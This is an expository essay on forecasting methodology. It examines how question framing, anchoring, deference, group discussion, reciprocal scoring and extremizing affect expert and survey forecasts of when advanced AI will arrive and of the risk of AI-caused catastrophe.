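The fixed-years framing also gave later dates in 2016 and 2022. In the LessWrong post *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, a former AI Impacts employee puts the gap at about 20 years in every round. The effect also appeared in people who weren't AI researchers. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reports that the group had already seen the effect when testing most of the questions on people from Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks.

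### Which years the question supplied

Published accounts disagree about the years in the HLMI question. Grace and colleagues' main text says that the survey "usually" supplied 10, 20 and 50 years, and the LessWrong post gives those figures for HLMI. But a footnote in the paper's appendix says the HLMI question used 40 years instead of 50. The 40 was a mistake in the 2016 questionnaire, and AI Impacts kept it so that later rounds would match. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) also gives 10, 20 and 40.

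The gap also appeared without the mistake. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2019 survey whose fixed-years questions gave the main sample horizons of 10, 20 and 50 years. The survey asked about a slightly easier milestone, machines that do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid human. The fixed-probabilities framing still produced timelines 57% shorter than the fixed-years framing did.

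The gap is also visible in the raw answers, before anyone fits a curve to them. These are the median answers on HLMI from AI Impacts' 2016 page and from Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 data:

| Question | 2016 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 15 | 5 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 40 | 20 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 100 | 50 |
| Chance within 10 years | 1% | 10% |
| Chance within 20 years | 10% | 30% |
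| Chance within 40 years | 30% | 50% |

In 2023, researchers asked for the year by which advanced AI would have a 50% chance of arriving gave a median answer 20 years away. When researchers were instead asked for the probability that it would arrive within 20 years, the median was 30%, and it reached 50% at 40 years.

The same effect appears in forecasts about familiar jobs. Adamczewski found that the median fixed-years respondent gave a 50% chance that machines could do a retail salesperson's job by 2043. In the fixed-probabilities group, about 85% of respondents thought the chance would reach 50% by 2043.

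### Why compression toward 50% is not enough

Compression alone can't produce this gap, although it can affect fixed-years respondents' answers, which are probabilities. Suppose a researcher believes the chance of HLMI is 20% within 10 years, 50% within 20 and 80% within 40. Under the compression formula, with a centre of 50% and a g of 0.6, they report 30%, 50% and 70%. Their curve is flatter but still passes 50% at 20 years, because compression toward 50% doesn't change an answer of 50%.

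The same is true of a group's median answer if everyone compresses in the same way. Compression could shift the group's average a little, because it moves some people's answers further than others', but the gap already appears in the medians.

The other two supplied years provide a further check. The table below compares the fixed-years group's answers with values calculated by treating the 2023 fixed-probabilities medians as the undistorted belief, interpolating between them linearly in log-odds, and compressing the results with a g of 0.6.

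| Years ahead | Implied by fixed probabilities | Compressed toward 50% | Compressed toward 10% | Fixed-years answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 29% | 15% | 10% |
| 20 | 50% | 50% | 29% | 30% |
| 40 | 81% | 71% | 50% | 50% |

Compression toward 50% should raise the 10-year answer and lower the 40-year answer. The fixed-years answers are lower at all three points.

Compression toward 10% fits much better, but this is weak evidence because the formula has two adjustable numbers and only three answers to match, and the calculation assumes that the fixed-probabilities group gave its true beliefs. The 2016 answers on full automation of labor, the parallel question about occupations, also count against a centre of 10%. The median fixed-probabilities respondent expected a 10% chance after 50 years, while the median fixed-years respondent gave 3% for the same period. Compression toward 10%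 would have left a 10% answer unchanged. To explain both milestones, the centre would have to be below 3%.

### Other explanations for the gap

The supplied years might act as anchors. Someone who has just read "10 years, 20 years, 40 years" might shift their estimate toward that range. Anchoring should move HLMI forecasts very little, because the fixed-probabilities group's median of 20 years is already in the middle of the range.

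Full automation of labor is a better test of anchoring because researchers expect it much later. In 2023, the fixed-probabilities group's median forecast for a 50% chance was 70 years, while the fixed-years group gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 50 years. Anchoring on those earlier dates should have made the fixed-years group's forecasts earlier, but they were again later. Its median chance within 50 years was 10%, which the fixed-probabilities group reached at 40 years.

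A respondent with no settled view might treat the years listed in a question as a guide to what counts as soon or late, and so give a low chance to the earliest year and a higher one to the latest. Someone shown 5, 10 and 20 years would then give much the same three percentages as someone shown 20, 40 and 80. AI Impacts could test this by randomly assigning respondents to one of the two lists.

Alternatively, people may start from the low end of whichever scale they answer on and not move far enough. When the question fixes the year, they start near 0% and report too small a chance, which makes the event look distant. When it fixes the probability, they start from today and name too early a date. This would explain why the framings shift forecasts in opposite directions, and why the gap tends to grow for more distant events. In 2016, the median date for a 50% chance of automating truck driving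 was 10 years away under both framings. For surgeons, it was 30 years under fixed probabilities and 50 under fixed years. For the job of AI researcher, the fixed-probabilities group put a 50% chance at 50 years, while the fixed-years group gave only a 10% chance within 50 years.

Because the experimental evidence on insufficient adjustment is mixed, this account needs to be tested directly. Researchers could ask some fixed-years respondents for the chance that HLMI will *not* be feasible within 20 years. If respondents start near 0% and adjust too little, they would understate that chance, and their forecasts would come out earlier instead of later.

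The fixed-probabilities framing may also discourage respondents from expressing doubt that the event will ever happen. Respondents give the year in which the chance reaches 90%, but someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that HLMI will never be feasible has no such year. They could write "never", which Grace and colleagues recorded as 100 million years, but the average answer to the 90% question was about 457,000 years, which implies that only about four of some 875 people did so. If many others had serious doubts but named a year anyway, their dates would be too early. A fixed-years respondent can express the same doubt by writing a low percentage.

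This evidence does not show which framing produces more accurate dates, but if people start too low on both scales, the right date probably lies between the two groups' answers.

### What fitting and averaging add

Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma curve to each person's three answers. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't match all three answers. Adamczewski found some bad fits, including one where the respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years and the fitted curve was at 99.98%. He then tried several other kinds of curve, including one that matches every answer exactly, and the combined forecast barely changed. Poor fits therefore can't explain the difference between the framings, which also appears in the raw medians.

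How analysts average the curves matters more. Grace and colleagues take the mean of all respondents' probabilities for each future year, and the headline date is the year that mean reaches 50%. Taking the median instead gives later dates for small probabilities and earlier dates for large ones. When Zhang and colleagues compared the mean with a different median method on their 2019 data, the 50% date for human-level machine intelligence hardly changed.

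The published date of 2116 for full automation is harder to interpret. Adamczewski found that researchers' probabilities for 2080 and 2100 fell into two groups, one near zero and the other near 100%. The mean can pass 50% even if few researchers gave a probability near 50%.

The date at which full automation reaches a 50% chance relies heavily on extrapolation. The fixed-years question stopped at 50 years, when the median answer was 10%. If the yearly chance stayed constant at the level that produces 10% over 50 years, the total would reach 50% after about 330 years. If the log-odds instead rose in a straight line through the median answers of 2% at 20 years and 10% at 50, the total would reach 50% after about 89 years. Gamma curves also assume that the event will eventually happen, which some respondents may doubt.

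### All tasks or all occupations

The headline dates for HLMI (2047) and full automation of labor (2116) are 69 years apart, about four times the gap between the two framings of the HLMI question. They were also more than 60 years apart in the 2016 and 2022 rounds. HLMI should not come first, because machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can presumably do every occupation. In 2016, the median date for automating the work of an AI researcher was also 10 years later than the median date for automating every task.

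Few readers hear about the later date for full automation. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 results. Seven gave a date for HLMI or full automation, and six of those gave only the HLMI date.

AI Impacts assigned the two questions at random, so the groups should have held similar views. The definitions are almost parallel, and AI Impacts told both groups to think about feasibility, not adoption. If the two phrases describe the same event, the gap is a framing effect. Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, and the questions differ in several ways that could contribute.

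"Task" and "occupation" may mean different things to respondents. A task may sound narrow and well specified, such as translating a text, while an occupation includes vague responsibilities. Some people may also think of tasks as mental work and occupations as including physical work. Others may have ignored the instruction and estimated when employers would actually replace everyone. Under any of these readings, a later date for full automation would be consistent, and the gap would reflect a difference in meaning.

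The groups also answered different questions beforehand. People in the full-automation group first gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named and dated an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. In 2016, the fixed-probabilities medians were 50, 100 and 200 years for this last occupation, and 50, 90 and 200 years for full automation, which was the next question.

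Respondents may have anchored on the date they had just given for the last occupation to be automated. But repeating that date is also good reasoning, because full automation can't happen before machines can do every occupation. Thinking of the hardest job may even have corrected an estimate that would otherwise have been too early.

People in the HLMI group, by contrast, may have given an early date for "every task" because they had just written several early dates. According to the LessWrong post, they first dated four tasks from a list of 39. Most tasks on the list were fairly easy, and in 2023 the combined forecasts gave all but six of them at least a 50% chance of being achieved within ten years.

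The post suggests a way to check whether the earlier questions affected the HLMI dates. Each person received four random tasks, so anyone with the survey data can compare people who got hard tasks with people who got easy ones. If the hard-task group gave later dates, the earlier questions influenced their answers. This would be close to a standard anchoring experiment, and AI Impacts has already published the data for it.

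Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". The full-automation group could allow for wars and other disasters. This difference can't explain much of the gap between the two forecasts. In 2023 the median fixed-years respondent gave HLMI a 30% chance within 20 years and full automation a 2% chance. For disruption to explain the whole gap, respondents would have to expect a 93% chance of a disaster large enough to prevent full automation in that time.

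Adamczewski treats the two questions as versions of one and gives them equal weight, which produces a median date of 2073. He argues that readers will otherwise pick whichever date suits them. He also points out that earlier analysts had already merged the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, so they had no principled objection to merging. His approach is reasonable if the questions mean the same thing to respondents, but otherwise 2073 combines the dates of two different events.

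### A survey in which the framings agreed

The gap between fixed-year and fixed-probability questions does not appear in every survey. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when an AI system would have subjective experience, meaning that it perceives and feels things from its own point of view (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025).

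Researchers who got fixed probabilities gave median dates of 2030 for a 10% chance, 2050 for a 50% chance and 2100 for a 90% chance. Those who got fixed dates gave median chances of 1% for 2024, 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100. After fitting a curve to each person's answers, Dreksler and colleagues found that people's median dates did not differ significantly between the framings (p = 0.88).

In the raw answers, the fixed-probabilities medians imply a chance of about 15% by 2034, lower than the 25% that the fixed-dates group gave. By 2100 they imply a higher chance, 90% compared with 70%. Compression of the fixed-dates answers toward 50% would produce this pattern, because it would raise the early chances and lower the late ones while leaving the middle of the curve in place. The pattern also resembles the result of Tversky and Kahneman's experiment with known quantities, in which people who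 gave odds were more cautious than people who named values.

It isn't clear why the HLMI surveys came out differently from the survey by Dreksler and colleagues. That survey used calendar dates instead of numbers of years, and its last date was 76 years away instead of 40. Its subject, subjective experience in AI, is also more speculative. Dreksler and colleagues think their fixed-probabilities form may have made the dates too early because it did not let people answer "never". This would matter for many respondents, because when the survey asked directly, researchers gave an average chance of 29% that AI will never have subjective experience.

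### Three scenarios and no fourth option

The dispute over LEAP's scenario question also concerned its answer options. The question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and panelists estimated what percentage of their fellow panelists would choose each scenario "as best matching the general level of AI progress". The average estimates were 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. In *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute initially presented these figures as the chances of each scenario occurring.

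One reader objected that even the slow scenario described a lot of progress. AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and could write a song as good as a major label's. Household robots could make coffee and load a dishwasher. Someone who expected less progress had no option that matched their view, and the label "slow" might suggest that this much was the least anyone should expect.

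A co-author of the panel's report replied that "best matching" covers futures outside the range, so a person who expects less progress than the slow scenario describes should count that future as slow. He thought the panelists would understand this. Other people had complained that AI had already achieved the slow scenario, which shows that readers can picture the same description very differently. The team had also tested a version with a section on current capabilities, but a longer survey tires respondents and can make their answers worse. He agreed that the published results should include the words "best matching".

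His reply answers the complaint that the form left out some futures, but the options could still have affected the percentages. People who spread their estimates too evenly will give each of three scenarios close to a third, and the figures of 23% and 28% for the outer scenarios leave 49% for the moderate one. To measure the effect, the institute could give half of the panel a fourth scenario with less progress than the slow one. If the two slowest scenarios together got much more than 28%, the number of options would be influencing the answers. The co-author wrote that LEAP includes tests of framing and that the institute would publish more about them.

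### Reading a headline date

A single median date is best read alongside the results under both framings. For HLMI in 2023, that means reporting "about 2040 or 2057, depending on the question" instead of 2047. Sarma and colleagues write that framing can move estimates for the same definition by 10 to 15 years, but here the fitted dates differ by 17 years and the raw medians by 20.

The spread between individuals is larger still. When asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of HLMI, the middle 70% of the fixed-probabilities group gave answers from 7 to 50. The middle 70% of the fixed-years group gave chances from 10% to 95% for HLMI within 40 years. Published graphs can hide this disagreement, because the narrow band around an average curve shows only how precisely the survey measured the average. Adamczewski recommends reporting at least two points on the combined curve,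 such as a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103 for his mixture of tasks and occupations.

The definition of the event also matters. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean comparison of forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), notes that one investor's annual report predicted "AGI 2027" without defining it. LEAP's panel gave a median of 2050 for AI that outperforms the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that AI able to replace a company's whole human research staff will probably arrive in 2027. Their forecast is also three years newer than the AI Impacts answers, so the difference between 2027 and 2047 is not due to wording alone.

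Older surveys usually asked only for the year by which advanced AI had a given probability of arriving. According to AI Impacts, their median dates for something like HLMI ranged from 2035 to 2050. These dates are most comparable to the 2016 survey's fixed-probabilities median of about 2057, not its combined forecast. A survey that used only fixed probabilities might have produced a considerably later date with fixed years, though Dreksler and colleagues' results show that the difference can be small.

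## Other people's forecasts and the case for independent first estimates

Once a forecast date such as 2047 has been in the news, many forecasters will see it before anyone asks for their own estimate. It can then act as an anchor, like the listing price of a house. But a published forecast also summarises what other informed people think, so moving toward it may be a bias or a sensible use of evidence.

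The background material on AI risk for participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament listed seven earlier forecasts and survey results. Four were 5%, and the others were 1 in 10, 0.05% and "0 to 10%". The AI experts' final median forecast for extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 3%. One participant suspected that others had taken 10% as the extreme opinion and had not wanted to go above it. That is possible, but the experts may also have given similar numbers because they already knew the arguments behind the earlier forecasts. Superforecasters saw the same list and their median was 0.38%, so the list alone can't explain the answers.

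An experiment could separate anchoring from deference. Researchers would show one group a figure of 20% from a random-number generator, a second group the same figure from a well-informed panel, and a third group no figure. Any shift in the first group relative to the third would be anchoring, because a random number is irrelevant to the question. The extra shift in the second group would mostly reflect trust in the panel.

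Outside an experiment, the best clue to anchoring is how forecasters respond to the quality of a source. A sensible forecaster moves further toward a panel's estimate if the panel has a good record, and hardly at all if the panel only repeated somebody else's number. Someone who moves equally far in both cases is probably anchoring.

### How much weight another forecast deserves

Researchers who study advice describe the final estimate as a mixture:

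final = (1 − w) × own + w × the other's

Here w is the weight on the other person's estimate. If you expect high-level machine intelligence in 2080, a colleague says 2040 and you settle on 2070, your w is 0.25. Teovanović's score for susceptibility to anchors is calculated the same way. A weight of 0.25 is too high if 2040 was a random number, but too low if your colleague knows much more than you do.

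The best weight depends on how large the two people's errors usually are. If neither tends to guess too early or too late, and their errors are unrelated, the weight that gives the smallest expected squared error is

w = variance of own errors / (variance of own errors + variance of the other's errors)

Two equally accurate people should each give the other's date a weight of 0.5. If your dates are typically off by ten years and your colleague's by five, you should give your colleague's date a weight of 100/(100 + 25), or 0.8.

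Forecasters who read the same papers tend to make the same mistakes. If s is the typical size of your errors, t is the typical size of the other person's, and r is the correlation between them, the best weight becomes

w = (s² − rst) / (s² + t² − 2rst)

If your error is ten years, your colleague's is five, and the correlation between them is 0.5, then w, the best weight on your colleague's date, is exactly 1, and your own date adds nothing. Two equally accurate people should still average their dates, but doing so lowers the variance of their errors by only 10% if the correlation is 0.8, compared with 50% if the errors are uncorrelated.

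Correlated errors also limit how much weight you should give a large group's average. If 100 people are each as accurate as you and all the errors are unrelated, you should give their average a weight of 0.99. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5 with one another but none with yours, the right weight is only about 0.66, and adding more people like them barely changes it.

In experiments published in 2000, Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger found that people gave other people's opinions less weight than their own. Later studies typically put the average weight on advice between 0.2 and 0.4. Jack Soll and Richard Larrick showed in 2009 that this average combines many questions on which people keep their own estimate unchanged with some on which they switch entirely to the other person's. People probably discount advice partly because they know the reasons for their own estimate but not for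 the other person's. They can therefore give too little weight to a good estimate, even though they can also give too much to a worthless number.

Nobody knows how large the errors in long-range AI forecasts are. The nearest evidence comes from the tournament's 38 near-term questions, where the Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate. If the same were true of the long-run questions, each group should have moved about halfway toward the other. The midpoint between the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% is 1.7% when averaging the percentages, or 1.1% when averaging the log-odds.

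The formula also assumes that your "own" estimate is independent of the other one. Suppose you would have said 2080, but you read the published date of 2040 first and it pulled you to 2060. If you then give the published date its fair weight of 0.5, you end up at 2050. You have counted the published date twice, giving it a total weight of 0.75. Writing down your estimate before you read the published one prevents this.

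Readers of the forecasts have a similar problem. If 50 forecasters all move halfway from 2080 to a published date of 2040, their average of 2060 looks like 50 new opinions, but the published date has half the weight in it. An analyst who then averages 2060 with 2040 also gives the published date a total weight of 0.75.

### When people see each other's answers

The best-known experiment on the harm of sharing estimates is Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues' *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011). They recruited 144 students in Zurich, in groups of 12, to answer six questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had in 2006. Each student answered every question five times, sitting alone at a computer, and earned money for answers close to the truth. Between rounds, students saw the group's average for two questions, everyone's answers for another two, and nothing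 for the last two.

When students saw others' answers, their estimates drew together and they became more confident, but the group's collective estimate did not become significantly more accurate. The truth more often ended up near the edge of the group's range or outside it, which made the range a worse guide for anyone consulting the group.

An identity called the diversity prediction theorem explains how individuals can improve while the group doesn't:

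(group average − truth)² = average squared individual error − variance of the estimates

Suppose the truth is 10 and two people say 4 and 12. Their average is 8. The squared individual errors are 36 and 4, which average 20, and the variance of the estimates is 16, so the squared error of the group's average is 4. After they talk, they say 7 and 9. Their average squared error falls from 20 to 5, but the variance falls from 16 to 1, so the group's squared error is still 4. The truth, which was between the two estimates, is now above both.

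The averages that Lorenz and colleagues showed students were sometimes very inaccurate. A few huge guesses pushed the students' average first estimate of Switzerland's population density to 2,644 people per square kilometre, when the true figure was 184. The researchers measured collective accuracy with the geometric mean, which huge guesses affect much less and which was too low on all six questions. An inflated average could therefore move the group's estimate in the right direction, and the collective error did fall slightly, especially when students saw averages. This was partly luck, as with the low anchor in the hotel-price experiment.

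Other experiments have found clear benefits from seeing other people's answers. Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola, in a 2017 paper on networks and the wisdom of crowds, had 1,360 people make estimates online and revise them. In some groups, each person saw the answers of a few others, and everyone had the same number of contacts. These groups' average estimates became more accurate even as the answers became more alike. People whose first answers were accurate tended to change them less, so they pulled the others toward the truth. In other groups, everyone saw one central person's answer and the group moved toward it, which helped only if that answer lay in the direction of the truth.

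Discussion helped in a larger experiment by Joaquin Navajas and colleagues, published in 2018. A live audience of 5,180 people in Buenos Aires answered general-knowledge questions alone, then discussed some of them in groups of five and agreed on a number. The average of the agreed answers from just four groups was more accurate than the average of everyone's initial answers. Unlike Lorenz's students, these participants could share reasons as well as numbers.

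Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) tried to explain why the results conflict in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*. They reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. They found that groups did better with equal influence among members when the first estimates were roughly symmetrical, but with unequal influence when a few estimates were far higher than the rest.

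The second result follows from how averages work. Suppose nine people expect a technology in 2050 and one says the year 3000. The average is 2145. If one person picked at random gets an extra third of the influence, there is a nine in ten chance that this person said 2050, which would lower the average to 2113. Forecasts of advanced AI are often lopsided, since some people expect it in a few years and others in centuries or never. But an organiser can protect against extreme answers by taking the median, here 2050, without letting anyone influence anyone else.

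Confidence affects who has influence. Moussaïd, Kämmer and colleagues (2013), in *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation*, showed 59 people another person's answer to factual questions, along with that person's stated confidence, and recorded how they revised their own answers. The researchers used these revisions to build a model in which a group's opinions converge on either a very confident member's view or a large cluster of similar opinions. Confidence may be a useful sign of knowledge on factual questions, but no one has had feedback on questions about 2100 that would teach them when their confidence is justified.

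### Procedures that start with a private estimate

Several methods try to keep the benefits of sharing information while limiting the influence of the estimate stated first or most forcefully. The oldest is Delphi, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Each expert answers a questionnaire privately. A coordinator collects the answers and sends back an anonymous summary, often with the reasons for unusually high or low ones. The experts then revise their answers, again privately, and the process repeats until the answers stop changing much. The result is usually the median of the last round.

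In an early application of the Delphi method that Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer published in 1963, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs a Soviet planner would need to cut American munitions production by a set amount. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 and their final ones from 167 to 360. Nobody could check these figures, so the experiment showed that the estimates moved closer together but not whether they were accurate.

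Later studies used questions with known answers. In a 2001 review, Gene Rowe and George Wright counted 12 studies in which Delphi was more accurate than averaging people's independent estimates, two in which it was less accurate and two ties. Compared with ordinary group discussion, Delphi was more accurate in five comparisons, less accurate in one and tied in two. These counts do not show how large the benefit was. Delphi also differs from ordinary discussion in several ways, including anonymity and repeated rounds, so the private first answer may account for only part of the benefit.

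The IDEA protocol adds open discussion. Its name stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", and its steps are as follows:

1. Each person studies the question alone and privately records a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best estimate.
2. A facilitator shows the group everyone's answers without names.
3. The group discusses the evidence, the reasons for the differences and what the question means. Members do not have to agree.
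4. Each person privately records a second set of answers.
5. The facilitator averages the second answers.

Victoria Hemming and colleagues tested the protocol in 2018 with 76 people in eight groups, who forecast 14 quantities about the Great Barrier Reef. The researchers scored the answers once the true values were known. The groups' averages were almost always more accurate than individuals' estimates, and the second round improved both. Some of the gain came from clearing up ambiguous wording, which would also help with terms such as "high-level machine intelligence". But everyone gave a private estimate first, so the study doesn't show how much worse the forecasts would have been without that step.

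The fourth step matters because requiring a group to agree on one answer can bring back the pressure that private estimates are meant to avoid. In a European food-safety assessment, *Inactivation of indicator microorganisms and biological hazards* (Koutsoumanis, Allende and colleagues, 2021), eight experts each gave probability ranges for 52 combinations of materials, treatments and microbes, then discussed them until they agreed on a single range for each. Although the first ranges were independent, the final ones could still reflect who argued most forcefully.

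As a simpler safeguard, Metaculus hides the community's median forecast for a while after a question opens so that the first few predictions don't have too much influence on later ones. Forecasters can still read each other's comments, and once the waiting period ends they can see the median and update. There is little direct evidence on how much this helps. Metaculus could measure it by hiding the median for longer on a random half of its new questions and comparing the spread and accuracy of forecasts between the two halves.

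Hiding the median for a fixed period also does little for questions that stay open for years, as many about advanced AI do, because anyone who joins after that period sees the median before forecasting. A better rule for those questions would hide the median from each person until they enter a forecast. A newcomer may still have read the number elsewhere, so the site could also ask what other forecasts they remember seeing.

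A private first estimate can have a cost too, since people may cling to a number they have already written down.

### Four months of argument in the 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament followed many of these recommendations. Participants first forecast alone, then worked in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's reasoning. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, most of the prize money was for things other than predicting extinction, such as persuading other participants.

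Morris reports that on the questions where participants had differed most, including extinction caused by AI, they disagreed nearly as much at the end as at the beginning. The organisers had expected discussion to bring the forecasts together. The Forecasting Research Institute found that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

The figures for the date of advanced AI in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) are more mixed. Over the tournament, the standard deviation of superforecasters' best estimates fell by 38%, while that of AI experts' best estimates rose by 35%. The final medians were 2060 for superforecasters and 2046 for AI experts. In this question, "advanced AI" meant a single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test with a questioner trying to expose it as a machine, answer expert questions in many fields, solve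 interview-level programming problems and quickly learn a classic video game.

The increase among the experts means little, because only nine of them answered. If eight had said 2046 and the ninth 2100, the ninth could have raised the standard deviation by 35% by changing to 2119. On a second question, about when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that artificial general intelligence exists, the superforecasters' spread fell by 42% and the experts' rose by 207%, but the experts' figure is based on only five people.

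The narrowing among superforecasters is based on forecasts from more than 30 people, so it is easier to take seriously. We would expect it if they anchored on their teammates' numbers, but also if they shared useful facts or corrected misreadings of the question. Dropouts may also have contributed if they had unusual views. The tournament had no comparison group that kept revising its forecasts without seeing anyone else's, so we can't tell these explanations apart.

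The tournament is evidence against the idea that everyone automatically moves toward other people's forecasts. Participants spent months among forecasts very different from their own and mostly kept their positions. The superforecasters' estimates also stayed far from the best-known public forecasts. When the tournament closed, Metaculus gave 2028 for a weaker definition of advanced AI and 2040 for a stronger one, and the superforecasters' median was 20 years later than the second date. Yet teams used other people's opinions as evidence. Hadshar lists two of their arguments for earlier dates: other forecasts had recently moved earlier, and people who had thought about the subject for a long time tended to expect AI sooner.

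Two groups that have equally good judgment, and know it, should end up closer together, so resisting other people's numbers isn't necessarily a virtue. Karger and colleagues, in their journal article on the tournament, write that the lack of movement would be puzzling if participants were weighing evidence as Bayes' rule requires. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially on questions so distant that they will never face embarrassing feedback. The participants most worried about AI also overestimated how worried others were, which may have made their own forecasts seem less unusual.

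Participants offered more ordinary explanations. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, some said that discussion in comment threads was slow, that replies could take more than a week, and that team loyalties made people stubborn. The dropout rate was 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts. One superforecaster complained that the organisers had spread the discussion over 59 questions instead of concentrating on the main disagreements.

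More focused discussion did not solve the problem. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the institute's later project with 22 people. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. The gap is more than five units of log-odds. Slow comment threads are therefore unlikely to fully explain what happened in 2022.

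The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that taking the median of participants' near-term forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasts. If everyone had converged on the same number early on, the median would have had fewer errors to cancel.

### Paying people to predict one another

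Ordinary prizes for accuracy don't work for questions about 2100, because the organisers can't pay anyone until the outcome is known. Under reciprocal scoring, the organisers instead divide good forecasters into separate groups and pay each person according to how close their forecast is to another group's median. If forecasters expect the other group to make a serious attempt at the truth, their own best strategy is to do the same. Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommends the method for long-range questions that are hard to score objectively.

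Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested it on ten questions that would have answers within weeks, including oil prices, temperatures and COVID-19 cases. They randomly divided 1,284 people into three groups. One group competed for prizes based on actual accuracy, another for prizes based on how close they came to a panel of superforecasters, and the third had a chance of a prize whatever they said. The table gives the median error on a standardised scale, where lower is better:

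| Basis for the prize | Error of the best estimate | Error of the whole distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Actual outcome | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Closeness to superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Chance | −0.34 | −0.32 |

Reciprocal scoring did as well as ordinary scoring for best estimates and slightly worse for whole distributions, and it beat the lottery on both. This is encouraging, but the participants were trying to match a panel whose own prizes depended on actual outcomes. In a tournament about 2100, people have to predict the forecasts of others who are also only predicting one another. The test questions also came with links to past data, which gave everyone a good reason to expect similar answers, but there is no such data for extinction risk.

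Forecasters may gather around an obvious number instead of an accurate one. In the paper's example, three forecasters win a prize only if they all give the same number of future pandemic deaths. They can agree on 0 without doing any work, on 100 million after a quick search, or on 500 million after careful modelling. Once all three have settled on any of these numbers, none can gain by changing alone. For extinction caused by AI, a figure of 5% that appears four times in the background reading would be easy to agree on.

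The mathematics of the incentive resembles the advice formula. Suppose a forecaster cares about being right with strength α and about matching the others with strength π, and that both losses grow with the square of the distance. Their best answer is

report = (α × own belief + π × expected average of the others) / (α + π)

The weight on the others' forecasts is π/(α + π). Someone who believes the risk is 0.1%, expects the others to say 3% and cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth will report about 2.3%. If they expect the others' average to equal their own best estimate, they will report what they believe. So the method encourages honesty only among people who think their colleagues are unbiased and have much the same information.

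Reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting another team's forecast, can also discourage them from using facts that the other team may not have. Karger and colleagues suggest large teams as a remedy. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding a particular article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This works less well if the team members all read the same things.

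In a second study, two teams of skilled forecasters used reciprocal scoring to estimate how 13 policies would affect American COVID-19 deaths. For the first four days, forecasters worked without seeing anyone else's forecasts. The two teams never communicated, but their rankings of the policies' effects in 2020 had a correlation of 0.83. In a survey afterwards, seven of 19 participants admitted they had sometimes reported forecasts that differed from their exact beliefs, by about 15% on average.

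The teams agreed with each other, but their forecasts were too low. In August 2020 their median forecasts were about 280,000 deaths for 2020 and 110,000 for 2021. The actual numbers were almost 379,000 for 2020 and almost 317,000 for just the first nine months of 2021. Both teams had used published models and news stories, so they could make the same errors without communicating.

The 2022 tournament reduced the danger of clustering by asking participants for both their own forecast and a prediction of what others would say. The prize depended only on the prediction about others, so a person could give 0.1% as their own forecast and predict 3% for others without losing money. But this also removed the direct reward for an accurate long-range forecast.

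The Forecasting Research Institute found that people who were better at predicting others' views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction. This may not be a reason to trust the lower figures, because superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, and they were about as good as the experts at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with one another, so they may simply know what their colleagues think.

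### Pushing an average away from the middle

The average of several sensible forecasts can be too cautious. Suppose two people start at 50% and each finds a different clue that favours an event by 7 to 3. Each says 70%, so their average is also 70%. But someone with both clues would multiply the odds, giving 49 to 9, or about 84%.

Extremizing, the method for undoing compression, can also correct for this. The formula is

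p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

where p is the group's probability and a is greater than 1. It multiplies the log-odds by a. With a = 2, 70% becomes about 84%, exactly the right answer in the example. A forecast of 5% becomes about 0.3%.

The correction works because the two people had different clues. If both had seen the same clue, the evidence would favour the event by only 7 to 3, and the right answer would be 70%. Raising it to 84% would count one clue twice. For n people with separate and equally strong evidence, a should equal n, and if they share all their evidence, a should be 1. Most groups are somewhere in between, and the right value depends on how much their information overlaps.

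Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner describe evidence for this in their 2015 book *Superforecasting*. In the Good Judgment Project, extremizing greatly improved the combined forecasts of ordinary teams, whose members shared information less well. It did little for teams of superforecasters, who had already told each other most of what they knew. The project could choose the extremizing parameter *a* using thousands of forecasts with known outcomes, which is not possible for questions about 2100.

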